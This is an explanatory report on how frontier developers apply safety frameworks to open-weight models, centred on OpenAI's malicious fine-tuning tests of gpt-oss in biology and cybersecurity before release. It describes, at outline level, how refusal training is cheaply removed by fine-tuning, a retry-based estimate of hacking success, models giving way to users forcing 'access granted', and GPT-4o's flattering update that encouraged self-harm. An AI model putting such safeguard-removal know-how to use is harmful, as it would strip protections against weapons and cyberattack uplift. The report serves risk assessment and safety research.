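# How developers of closed frontier models apply their safety frameworks to the models they release openly

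## Open weights, capability thresholds and what a safety framework requires

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's knowledge. Journalists often call such models open source. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" because most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers reach it through a website or an API, which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers.

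OpenAI, Google and Amazon keep their flagship models closed but publish the weights of others (gpt-oss, Gemma and Ergo, respectively). Microsoft, which long relied on OpenAI's closed models, publishes the weights of its Phi family. Nvidia has no comparable closed flagship, but it publishes both a safety framework and the large open Nemotron models, so the question of how a developer applies its framework to open models arises there too.

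A safety framework is a company's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches them. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* originated in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024. Many of the requirements in these policies depend on the company running the model itself, but anyone can run a model once its weights are public.

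### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's machines. The developer can therefore update safety filters, revoke a customer's access, watch for patterns of abuse or shut the system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes. The developer can't do any of this to a copy running on someone else's computer, because it can't see what the user asks and has no account to ban. It can ship a filter with the weights, but the user can choose not to run it.

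Developers also cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, but went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because existing copies would keep working even if the company stopped offering the file.

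An openly released model retains its training, including its training to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can undo this refusal training. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The software gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats. Businesses do this to teach a model their own paperwork or a language it handles badly. An attacker can use the same procedure to weaken the refusals with examples of a model complying, or to add skill with material from a dangerous field.

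Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model can take little data, time or money. Researchers have tried to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that fewer than 100 training examples can reverse those defenses. Even when a model resists for thousands of training steps, Casper and colleagues observe, the attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable the safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users will lack the skill or the wish to do this. But one capable team can remove the safeguards and repost the model, and Tse and colleagues point out that everyone else then only has to download it.

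The most durable known protection is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering out text related to biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as safeguards added after training did. But a model that knows nothing about biological threats can still answer questions about them when the user pastes in a textbook or a paper, according to work that Casper and colleagues review.

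### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force when the company released gpt-oss, is a typical example. It tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two capability thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice with only basic technical training in making a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human intervention.

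Testing starts with automated evaluations, each with a preset score that indicates the model may be near a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI staff, which can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. The group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. If the finding is High, OpenAI may not deploy the model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI lists three kinds of argument that could show its safeguards against malicious users are sufficient: the model refuses harmful requests and withstands attempts to trick it, monitoring catches abusers before they do too much damage, or the company gives access only to people it has reason to trust.

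The other frameworks use different terms but broadly similar logic. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. In April 2026 Google added a lower set, tracked capability levels, for significant but not severe harm. If a model reaches neither, Google considers its risk acceptable for deployment. Microsoft rates each risk low, medium, high or critical. It allows models rated low or medium to be released under its ordinary responsible-AI rules and requires further review and mitigation for those rated high or critical.

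In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The safeguards OpenAI had been building for such models rely heavily on the developer running the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor that inspects a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces during training, testing and internal use. The monitor passes suspicious cases to automated investigators and pages staff when a likely breach is serious. It uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, and someone who downloads a model to misuse it will not spend that computing on monitoring. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to include such safeguards.

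### Why a threshold can bar an open release

Suppose an invented company, Alder, tests its models on 100 questions about rescuing failed virology experiments and sets its threshold at 70 correct answers. (Real thresholds are descriptions in words, and companies weigh several kinds of evidence against them, but a single number makes the example simpler.) Its model Alder Large gets 80. Alder may still sell access to the model if it filters dangerous requests, watches for people who get round the filter, bans them, and checks who its biology customers are. If Alder published the weights, anyone who downloaded them could leave out the filter, would have no account for Alder to close, and could train the refusals away in an afternoon. None of Alder's safeguards would then meet its own requirement, so the threshold that calls for more safeguards on the hosted model in effect bans releasing the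 weights.

Alder Small answers 60 questions correctly, which is below the threshold. Alder's framework requires no extra safeguards at that level, whether the model is hosted or published, so the release decision depends entirely on that finding. Someone might later get 75 correct answers out of the model, which would show that the finding was wrong. Alder could correct the mistake within a few days on a hosted model by turning on the filter it built for Alder Large, but it could do nothing about copies of a published model already in circulation.

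The security requirements in the actual frameworks are a second and more literal obstacle to open release. They apply to any model over the threshold, alongside safeguards against misuse, and are meant to stop anyone from stealing the weights. OpenAI requires strictly limited access to the weights of High models, and Microsoft requires encryption. No company can meet either requirement for weights that it releases to the public.

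Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold also has different consequences for open and hosted models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy Californian and European law, discloses that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Such caution requires some filters and staff time for a hosted model but would prevent the release of an open one, so a developer that wants to publish has a reason to interpret unclear results as below the threshold.

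Google's and OpenAI's frameworks both allow exceptions. Google may accept weaker security for a model over a threshold if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. For misuse dangers, it must still find the remaining risk of harm acceptable, and it may consider what other public models can already do in that judgment. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must then disclose the change publicly, show that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

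Both companies base their reasoning here on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools. Absolute risk is the risk a model poses in itself, whatever else is available. The capability thresholds themselves are closer to absolute risk. OpenAI measures a novice's gain in biology against the tools of 2021, and Google measures misuse against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release does not change the threshold. Microsoft allows the comparison at an earlier stage, since it may consider the open-weight models already available when it decides which grade a model has reached. Critics of marginal-risk reasoning note, among other things, that small additions can accumulate over many releases.

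### Three kinds of evidence for a below-threshold finding

The weakest evidence comes from screening, which means using a definition, the model's size or its general benchmark scores to decide whether it needs dangerous-capability tests. All three frameworks allow this. Google defines a frontier model partly by whether its abilities come near or exceed those of other Google models. For models that aren't at the frontier, it may use origin, size and general benchmarks to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. Microsoft first runs benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, and tests for dangerous capabilities only if the results are at frontier level. OpenAI applies its framework to deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, and ordinarily requires nothing more when it shrinks or adapts a model it has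 already found to be below its High threshold.

The reasoning is that a model with mediocre overall capabilities will also be mediocre at making weapons. That is probably right for a model far behind the frontier, but less reliable for one closer to it. A model trained heavily on biology or code may be better at those subjects than its overall scores suggest, and screening doesn't measure what the model could do after someone else trains it further. If Alder had relied on screening, it might never have tested Alder Small on the 100 questions.

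An as-released test puts the questions to the model as the company publishes it, refusals included. This gives direct evidence about the danger, but a refusal counts as a failure to answer. If Alder Small, as released, declines a third of the questions and gets 40 right, the 40 partly reflects how often it refuses. The earlier figure of 60 came from a version with the refusals removed, which is a modest first step toward what an attacker would do. OpenAI also requires testers of its hosted models to use a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds. Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests of a model's inputs and outputs can only set a lower bound on its worst behavior.

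In a worst-case test, the developer modifies the model as a capable attacker might, by removing the refusals, training it further on material from the dangerous field and connecting it to useful tools, and then runs the dangerous-capability tests on the result. If Alder fine-tunes Alder Small on virology papers and it then scores 75, the model is over the threshold and Alder should not release the weights. Screening might have passed this model without a test, and an as-released test would have put it 30 points below the threshold.

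There is wide agreement that an open release calls for this kind of testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats analysis under malicious fine-tuning as necessary for any worst-case assessment. OpenAI gives fine-tuning as its example of how to adapt a test for a planned release of weights, and lists such a release among the changes that can make an earlier assessment out of date. Microsoft includes fine-tuning in its deeper assessment and wants the effort to match the resources of the relevant attackers.

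A worst-case test covers only the attacks that the developer thought of and tried. Casper and colleagues list methods that researchers have studied much less than fine-tuning, including merging two models and deleting selected parts of one. Techniques also improve after release, so OpenAI regards any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Tse and colleagues would add a margin by setting lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones. A worst-case test already accounts for one of their reasons, which is what an attacker can extract from the weights. It does not account for the other, which is that if a model is wrongly found to be below the threshold, the developer can fall back on monitoring and account bans only if the model is closed.

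Few developers have published such a test. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of the leading open-weight models and found that most did not mention tampering. To their knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model to come with reported results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. OpenAI called the procedure malicious fine-tuning.

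## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The same day, five OpenAI researchers published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which describes their attempt to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity, and compared the modified models with a closed OpenAI model, rival open-weight models and, in biology, human experts. They note that the developers of earlier open models, including Google's first Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, relied on tests of how often the models, as released, refused unsafe requests.

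OpenAI mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed reasoning model it had judged to be below its High threshold. The modified model scored below o3 on most tests and slightly above the best open models on some. After reviewing the work, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and the company released the gpt-oss weights.

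### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good training software, can collect specialist material and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed this attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Someone who could would gain much less from the release.

The imagined attacker's seven-figure budget is generous. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the final training run for the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $4 million at an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour. The attacker could perhaps have paid for that run, so the assumption that they couldn't build their own gpt-oss depends mostly on expertise, data and the cost of the experiments that come before a final run.

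This attacker is also far more skilled than the novice in OpenAI's biology threshold. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice probably could not have assembled some of their training material, so in this respect their test should overstate what a novice could get from the model without a skilled team's help.

The researchers mostly used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. They ran this training on the in-house system that OpenAI uses for its commercial reasoning models, a system few real attackers could match.

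OpenAI modified gpt-oss in two ways. It rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought the refusal rate close to zero and, with some adjustment, left scores on general science questions intact. It also trained the model to be more capable in each dangerous field. For biology, the model practised answering questions with a web browser and trained on specialist material, some of it aimed at its weakest skill. For cybersecurity, it practised on hacking puzzles. OpenAI published only an outline of these procedures and did not release the modified weights. It judged that an outline would give attackers little help and that other developers would benefit from knowing how the test worked.

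The study left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI's framework tracks. A model is High in that category if it would help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer working as their assistant. Wallace and colleagues judged gpt-oss to be far below this. They also doubted that a little more training would change much, because OpenAI had already trained it on many software and research tasks before release. OpenAI did run its self-improvement tests on the released model and on a version without refusals. On one test, which asks a model to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff, gpt-oss scored only two points below o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models. OpenAI therefore based its below-threshold finding for self-improvement on removing the refusals and on an argument about further training, but did not do that training.

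### What the biology tests measure

It would be unethical to test whether a model helps novices make a weapon by letting them try, so OpenAI uses sets of questions about the knowledge and skills that it thinks novices need but lack. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves. The study's main biology results come from four of these sets.

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find a mistake in a laboratory protocol, the written instructions for an experiment. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from an existing benchmark and made them harder by removing the answer options. Each question includes a published protocol with a serious error inserted, describes what went wrong when someone followed it, and asks how to fix it. For example, a question might give a standard method for copying DNA with one temperature wrong, report that no copies appeared, and ask what to change. Nineteen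 scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience also took the test. OpenAI uses 54% as its expert baseline, which the model card describes as the experts' consensus score and Wallace and colleagues describe as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The model card gives 42% for the median expert.

The tacit knowledge test is multiple choice and covers things that people in a field know but seldom write down. An outsider could answer some questions only by tracking down a paper's authors, and others are easy only for someone who has tried the procedure. OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and has never published them, so no model can have seen them in training. The expert baseline of 80% is the score obtained by choosing the most common expert answer to each question. This is a demanding standard because it cancels out individual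 mistakes. An actual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%.

Gryphon also helped write a set of long-form questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. This is the one set of the four that the published gpt-oss mostly refuses to answer. The expert baseline is only about 20%.

OpenAI created a new benchmark, TroubleshootingBench, because ProtocolQA uses published protocols, which may be in a model's training data. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that are not available online, then wrote three questions about errors in each. Twelve other experts answered one question per procedure, and their 80th percentile score was 36.4%.

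### Biology results

The table gives the percentage scores that Wallace and colleagues reported on these four sets. The o3 scores are for a version without refusals and with web browsing. The researchers tested the three rival open models, all from Chinese companies, as released and without browsing, though they used trick prompts and repeated sampling to get past the models' refusals.

| | ProtocolQA | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | TroubleshootingBench |
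|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 26.5 | 68.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 22.5 | 67.0 | 62.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, browsing added | 25.6 | 75.4 | 66.9 | 24.6 |
| Fully modified | 28.2 | 75.7 | 71.5 | 25.7 |
| o3 | 39.2 | 76.9 | 72.0 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 23.8 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.4 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 22.1 | 67.8 | 76.8 | 16.7 |
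| Expert baseline | 54 | 80 | 20 | 36.4 |

The results on the long-form questions show most clearly why testing a model only as released is not enough. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. With refusals removed, but before any extra training in biology, it scored 62.5%, three times the expert baseline.

On ProtocolQA, by contrast, the released model got 26.5%, or about 29 of the 108 questions, and the fully modified model got 28.2%, one or two questions more. o3 got about 42 right, the median expert about 45, and the 54% expert baseline corresponds to about 58. The modifications therefore closed less than a tenth of the gap between the released model and the expert baseline, even though the researchers had added training material specifically for debugging protocols.

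Even that small gain may be due to chance. If each question is treated as an independent trial, a score of around 28% on 108 questions has a standard error of about four points. The two intermediate versions of gpt-oss both scored lower than the released one, which also suggests noise, since a web browser and a willingness to answer are unlikely to have made the model worse at fixing protocols. The 11-point gap between the modified model and o3 is harder to explain by chance, particularly since both answered the same questions.

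The modified model scored well below o3 on the two sets about fixing experiments and about the same as o3 on the other two. On tacit knowledge, the two models were within about a point of each other, but the sources disagree on which was ahead. The paper's text puts the modified model ahead, while the paper's chart and the model card put o3 ahead.

How the modified model compared with experts depended heavily on the kind of question. It far exceeded the expert baseline on long-form questions. On tacit knowledge it scored 75.7%, below the experts' consensus but well above the 63% of a strong individual expert. It was clearly worse than people who do this work only on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI similarly concludes in the model card that the model is strong on written questions about biology but does not yet reach the company's indicative thresholds for debugging complicated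 protocols. The biology finding thus depends a great deal on two sets of questions about failed experiments. If debugging turned out to matter less to a novice than OpenAI believes, little in these scores would separate gpt-oss from High.

No single open model was best at everything. Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1-0528 had the highest scores on the long-form questions, though OpenAI considered the differences within the noise. Kimi K2 came within about a point of the modified gpt-oss on tacit knowledge, and DeepSeek was four points behind it on ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench, the released and modified versions of gpt-oss both beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin, and the best rival was more than seven points behind the modified version. This is the exception to OpenAI's statement that other open models already came close. It matters because OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench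 to avoid questions that models might have seen before.

OpenAI also tested whether using more computation to answer each question would raise the scores. It had the modified model answer each question many times independently and took the most common answer. This did not improve the scores on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

### SecureBio's outside tests

OpenAI also had SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, run its own tests. Four were automated. One covers the knowledge needed to work with certain pathogens, and another basic methods in molecular biology. The third is a set of 70 open questions that require expertise only a handful of specialists have. The fourth, the Virology Capabilities Test, is about troubleshooting experiments with viruses.

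Wallace and colleagues report that the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average across these four tests. It scored roughly three to five points higher than Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek's model, which they used as a stand-in for DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. This result is less reassuring than the one from OpenAI's own question sets, where the modified model scored below o3 on average. SecureBio's assessment also included design tasks, agentic tasks, and manual probing by experts. According to OpenAI, the modified model was less reliable than o3 across the whole assessment, and its answers had less depth. Both findings can be true, since a model can match another on short questions and still do worse on long tasks, but the paper includes only the scores from the automated tests.

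SecureBio finished its testing before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were released, so it tested neither model. OpenAI later compared both with gpt-oss on internal tests and found them competitive.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that laboratory work often depends on interpreting ambiguous results by eye, and SecureBio built its virology test around that kind of help. gpt-oss can only read text, so it took only the 101 questions that need no picture, which do not test image interpretation. OpenAI considers the model's inability to see a real limit on its usefulness in a laboratory. It is, but an attacker could have a second model describe a photograph and give gpt-oss the description. OpenAI's study reports no test of such a pairing.

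### Does halving the biology data help?

Before release, OpenAI had also tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge by changing its training data. It reused filters from an older model, GPT-4o, to remove hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, and cut several biology-related datasets to about half their usual weight. The study includes a rough check of whether reducing the weight of the biology data worked.

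To test whether halving the biology data had weakened gpt-oss in biology, the researchers compared it with o4-mini, which is about as good on general tests of science and mathematics but had its biology data at full weight. They removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training mixture they had used on gpt-oss, then ran the biology tests on both models. gpt-oss did about as well as its general scores would predict, so the halving had no clear effect.

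Wallace and colleagues conclude from this that halving the biology data, an easy precaution, did not add much safety, and that an attacker who put the missing text back might not gain much. The second conclusion is weaker, because a model that saw half of a dataset may have learned most of what the whole would have taught it, while a model that never saw the hazardous documents may have a great deal left to learn. Wallace and colleagues list restoring those filtered documents among the things that could raise the model's capabilities further than they did. Also, with only two models, which surely differ in other ways, a modest effect of the halving could easily go unnoticed.

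The result is consistent with the more encouraging experiments on filtering, such as those in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), because OpenAI's comparison measured the effect of leaving half of a subject in the training text, while in those experiments researchers tried to remove the subject.

### Cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking-competition puzzles where the player breaks a deliberately flawed program or code to find hidden text. They trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges, which ranged from high-school to college level or had no stated level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model could use standard hacking tools and a browser, but the researchers blocked websites that publish solutions. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded.

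The training raised the model's score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and left it three points below o3 by the model card's figures. The researchers then tried other methods, such as having the model learn from successful attempts by a precursor of o3, or propose several next steps and pick the best. None added more than four points.

OpenAI also tested the models in five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps, for example to get from one machine to another inside an online shop. Without hints, every model scored zero on all five. The paper implies that the models had some success with hints, but the model card states that none of them solved any scenario even then. OpenAI had no human scores for comparison, but it expects that a security professional could solve all five networks and most of the puzzles.

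Wallace and colleagues explain the small gains in cybersecurity by comparing them with biology, where most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser. Neither helped much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. After training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Its failures usually came from a general weakness in carrying out long tasks. It lost time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, ignored hints or gave up on a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on long tasks in general, so the researchers weren't surprised that a few hundred hacking puzzles made little difference.

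That explanation is plausible, but it also suggests how an attack might be improved. An outer program can partly correct for poor time management and giving up early by keeping notes for the model, dividing up the work and sending the model back to unfinished leads. The paper cites several earlier studies in which such programs improved results, and acknowledges that the one it used was basic.

An attacker can also simply keep trying. To estimate how far that would go, the researchers fitted a curve to the success rates they had measured:

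$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved within k attempts, p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. To illustrate, if α is 1, each attempt is independent, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time needs 14 attempts to reach 75%. If α is 0.5, the same model needs more than 170, because most retries fail in the same way as earlier ones. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, the fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts.

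OpenAI calls the estimate naive. It thinks that needing so many attempts would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but that an attacker with resources could make them offline, for instance when searching open-source code for flaws. The offline case is more worrying for an open-weight model because only the attacker sees the failed attempts.

### How far the scores support a finding below High

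OpenAI reasoned that because o3 was below High and the modified gpt-oss was on the whole no better than o3, the modified gpt-oss was below High too. In cybersecurity, this reasoning holds up well for August 2025. OpenAI considered all its released models to be far below the threshold, and none of the models in the study could get through a simulated network unaided. OpenAI says that good scores on these tests would not prove that a model is High, but argues that very bad scores do show that it lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself.

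The margin below OpenAI's High threshold is smaller in biology. On 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI published its safety report on ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology as a precaution. The decision doesn't show that ChatGPT Agent had reached the threshold, but it means OpenAI could no longer rule that out for its newest closed system. METR (2025), an outside evaluator that reviewed the method, noted that o3 was itself near the threshold. The modified gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's automated tests, which leaves only a small margin. The paper doesn't compare the modified gpt-oss with ChatGPT Agent on the same biology questions, which would have addressed this most directly.

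Wallace and colleagues mention the ChatGPT Agent decision as a reason why the biology tests were especially important. They also say that they weren't trying to settle the risk level. OpenAI decides that from the test results, its threat models, the available safeguards and other considerations, and their paper was one contribution to the decision. Readers can't reconstruct the finding from the published scores, because these don't include the score at which OpenAI would have called the model High. The best evidence that the model was still some distance below High is the 11-point gap to o3 on ProtocolQA and the gap of six or seven points on TroubleshootingBench.

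Another weakness of the comparison with rival open models is that the researchers didn't fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking as they did gpt-oss, or give them a browser in the internal tests. They reply that this mostly favours gpt-oss. If an unmodified rival matches a gpt-oss that OpenAI has tried to make as dangerous as possible, the rival is at least as capable, and the same treatment would probably make it more so. This reasoning is right for judging marginal risk, since the unequal treatment makes gpt-oss look more exceptional than it was. But that treatment can't explain the results on TroubleshootingBench, where the released gpt-oss, without the extra fine-tuning or a browser, already scored higher than all three.

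Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run and modify. OpenAI made gpt-oss-120b small enough to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip, which makes it cheaper to run and modify than a model that needs several. In its paper, OpenAI concedes that ease of fine-tuning could affect a model's marginal risk even if the model scores no higher than its rivals, but it didn't try to measure this.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues slightly changed the wording of their conclusion about the rivals. In 2025 they wrote that the findings had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they write instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm from releasing it "is limited" (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2026). In the 2025 paper they also wrote that a developer should consider absolute risk as well, since a series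 of small steps could carry open models over a threshold.

It's harder to say whether the modified model was the worst case. OpenAI lists several reasons why a determined attacker might do better. Its training sets were fairly small and had gaps. The cybersecurity set, for example, was strong on cryptography but contained no real examples of zero-days, which are flaws a program's makers don't yet know about. OpenAI also used simple tools, and didn't try specialised software or combine several models.

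The small gains from specialist training have two possible explanations. OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss so thoroughly before release that it was already near its limit, as the researchers tend to think, or the extra training may have been too weak to show what the model could do. The variety of failed attempts in cybersecurity favours the first explanation. The evidence is thinner in biology. Once the refusals were removed and the model had a browser, the specialist material added between 0.3 and 4.6 points, depending on the test, and the study doesn't show what a much larger collection would have added. "Worst case" here means the most that a small team at OpenAI could get out of the model with the company's best training methods in the time before a launch.

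The study dates from the summer of 2025, and its remarks on the frontier soon went out of date. Wallace and colleagues wrote that all existing models were well below High in cybersecurity. By May 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten runs in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten. Both models are closed, so these results don't show that gpt-oss was more dangerous than OpenAI thought. But an attacker can now use much better models as teachers than the precursor of o3 used in the study, although an attacker with access to a stronger open model would probably start from that instead of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at the same pace, even small open models might reach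 High, and developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model towards certain tasks.

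## How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss and what outside reviewers said

OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention with R1, an open-weight reasoning model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then admitted that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness, as Goldman reports in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025). By April, OpenAI had announced its own open model. It postponed the launch twice before releasing gpt-oss in August.

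### The postponements of June and July 2025

OpenAI first aimed to release the model by the end of June. That month, Altman postponed it until later in the summer because the research team had made unexpected progress that needed more time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. He called the work "quite amazing" but never explained it, as BGR pointed out in *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*.

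The second delay was about safety. With the launch due the following week, Altman wrote on 11 July that the team needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that he didn't know how long this would take. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) also quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, on why the bar was high: "This one can't be deprecated" (retired). Neither man mentioned a worrying test result in the quoted posts. Altman didn't connect this delay to the earlier one, though OpenAI would have needed to repeat some tests if the June advance had made the model more capable.

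Less than a week after the second postponement, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology because it was no longer confident that the model was below the threshold. At the time, it was also preparing to release gpt-oss, which would be irreversible.

Other companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking partway through the testing, and those models' scores made it easier to argue that gpt-oss would add little to what was already available.

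### The questions OpenAI set itself

The Preparedness Framework in force had no section on open-weight models, and OpenAI mentioned releasing weights in it only three times, in passing. OpenAI suggested "doing finetuning if the weights will be released" as part of testing, and recognized that a release can make an earlier assessment out of date. It also listed releasing weights in a table of possible safeguards, alongside rate limits and fine-tuning access, as a form of access that it could vary from one actor to another. OpenAI seems to have had in mind giving weights to selected, trusted parties. It set no higher standard of proof for a release that it could not undo, and it left outside review to its own discretion.

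OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) first reports that gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, did not reach the company's indicative thresholds (preset warning scores) for High in any of the three tracked categories as released. OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

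The first question follows directly from the framework's statement about fine-tuning. The second was not required, since a "no" to the first was formally enough for release. OpenAI asked it only about biology, where gpt-oss was most capable, and answered that at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss on most tests.

OpenAI describes running the threshold tests and the malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b. For gpt-oss-20b, it presumably reasoned that a smaller, similarly trained model would be less dangerous. That is probably right, since the smaller model knows less, but the two models perform similarly in some areas. On a test of fixing real software bugs, the smaller model scored 60.7% and the larger one 62.4%. The smaller model can also run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, so many more people can run it.

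### The Safety Advisory Group and the release

OpenAI published the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that even the modified gpt-oss-120b was below High in biology and cybersecurity, but not the group's reasoning or any disagreement within it.

The group is not independent of the company's management. Under the framework, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can make decisions without involving the group. A committee of OpenAI's board can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and staff can request a summary. It also promises to publish the scope of testing, the results and its reasoning for deploying the model, but reserves the right to redact or summarize these to protect safety or intellectual property.

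OpenAI released both models on 5 August 2025 with a short usage policy and under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify them and use them commercially. Goldman reports that OpenAI declined to compare their general performance with that of Chinese open models, leaving that to others. But OpenAI had already compared them with Chinese open models in its biology assessment, and relied on that comparison to argue that the release added little risk.

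OpenAI left some responsibility for safety to the developers who would build products with gpt-oss. It called its safety document a model card instead of a system card because other companies would decide how to use the models, and it warned that some of them would need to add safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted products. One way to add a safeguard is to put rules in the system message, a set of instructions that should take priority over the user's. The gpt-oss models were worse than o4-mini at keeping such rules in a test where users tried to make them break one and say "access granted". gpt-oss-120b resisted 78% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. Both models were about as good as o4-mini, though, at resisting known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

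### What OpenAI asked METR to review

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to comment on its fine-tuning method: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and results from a modified o4-mini, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers.

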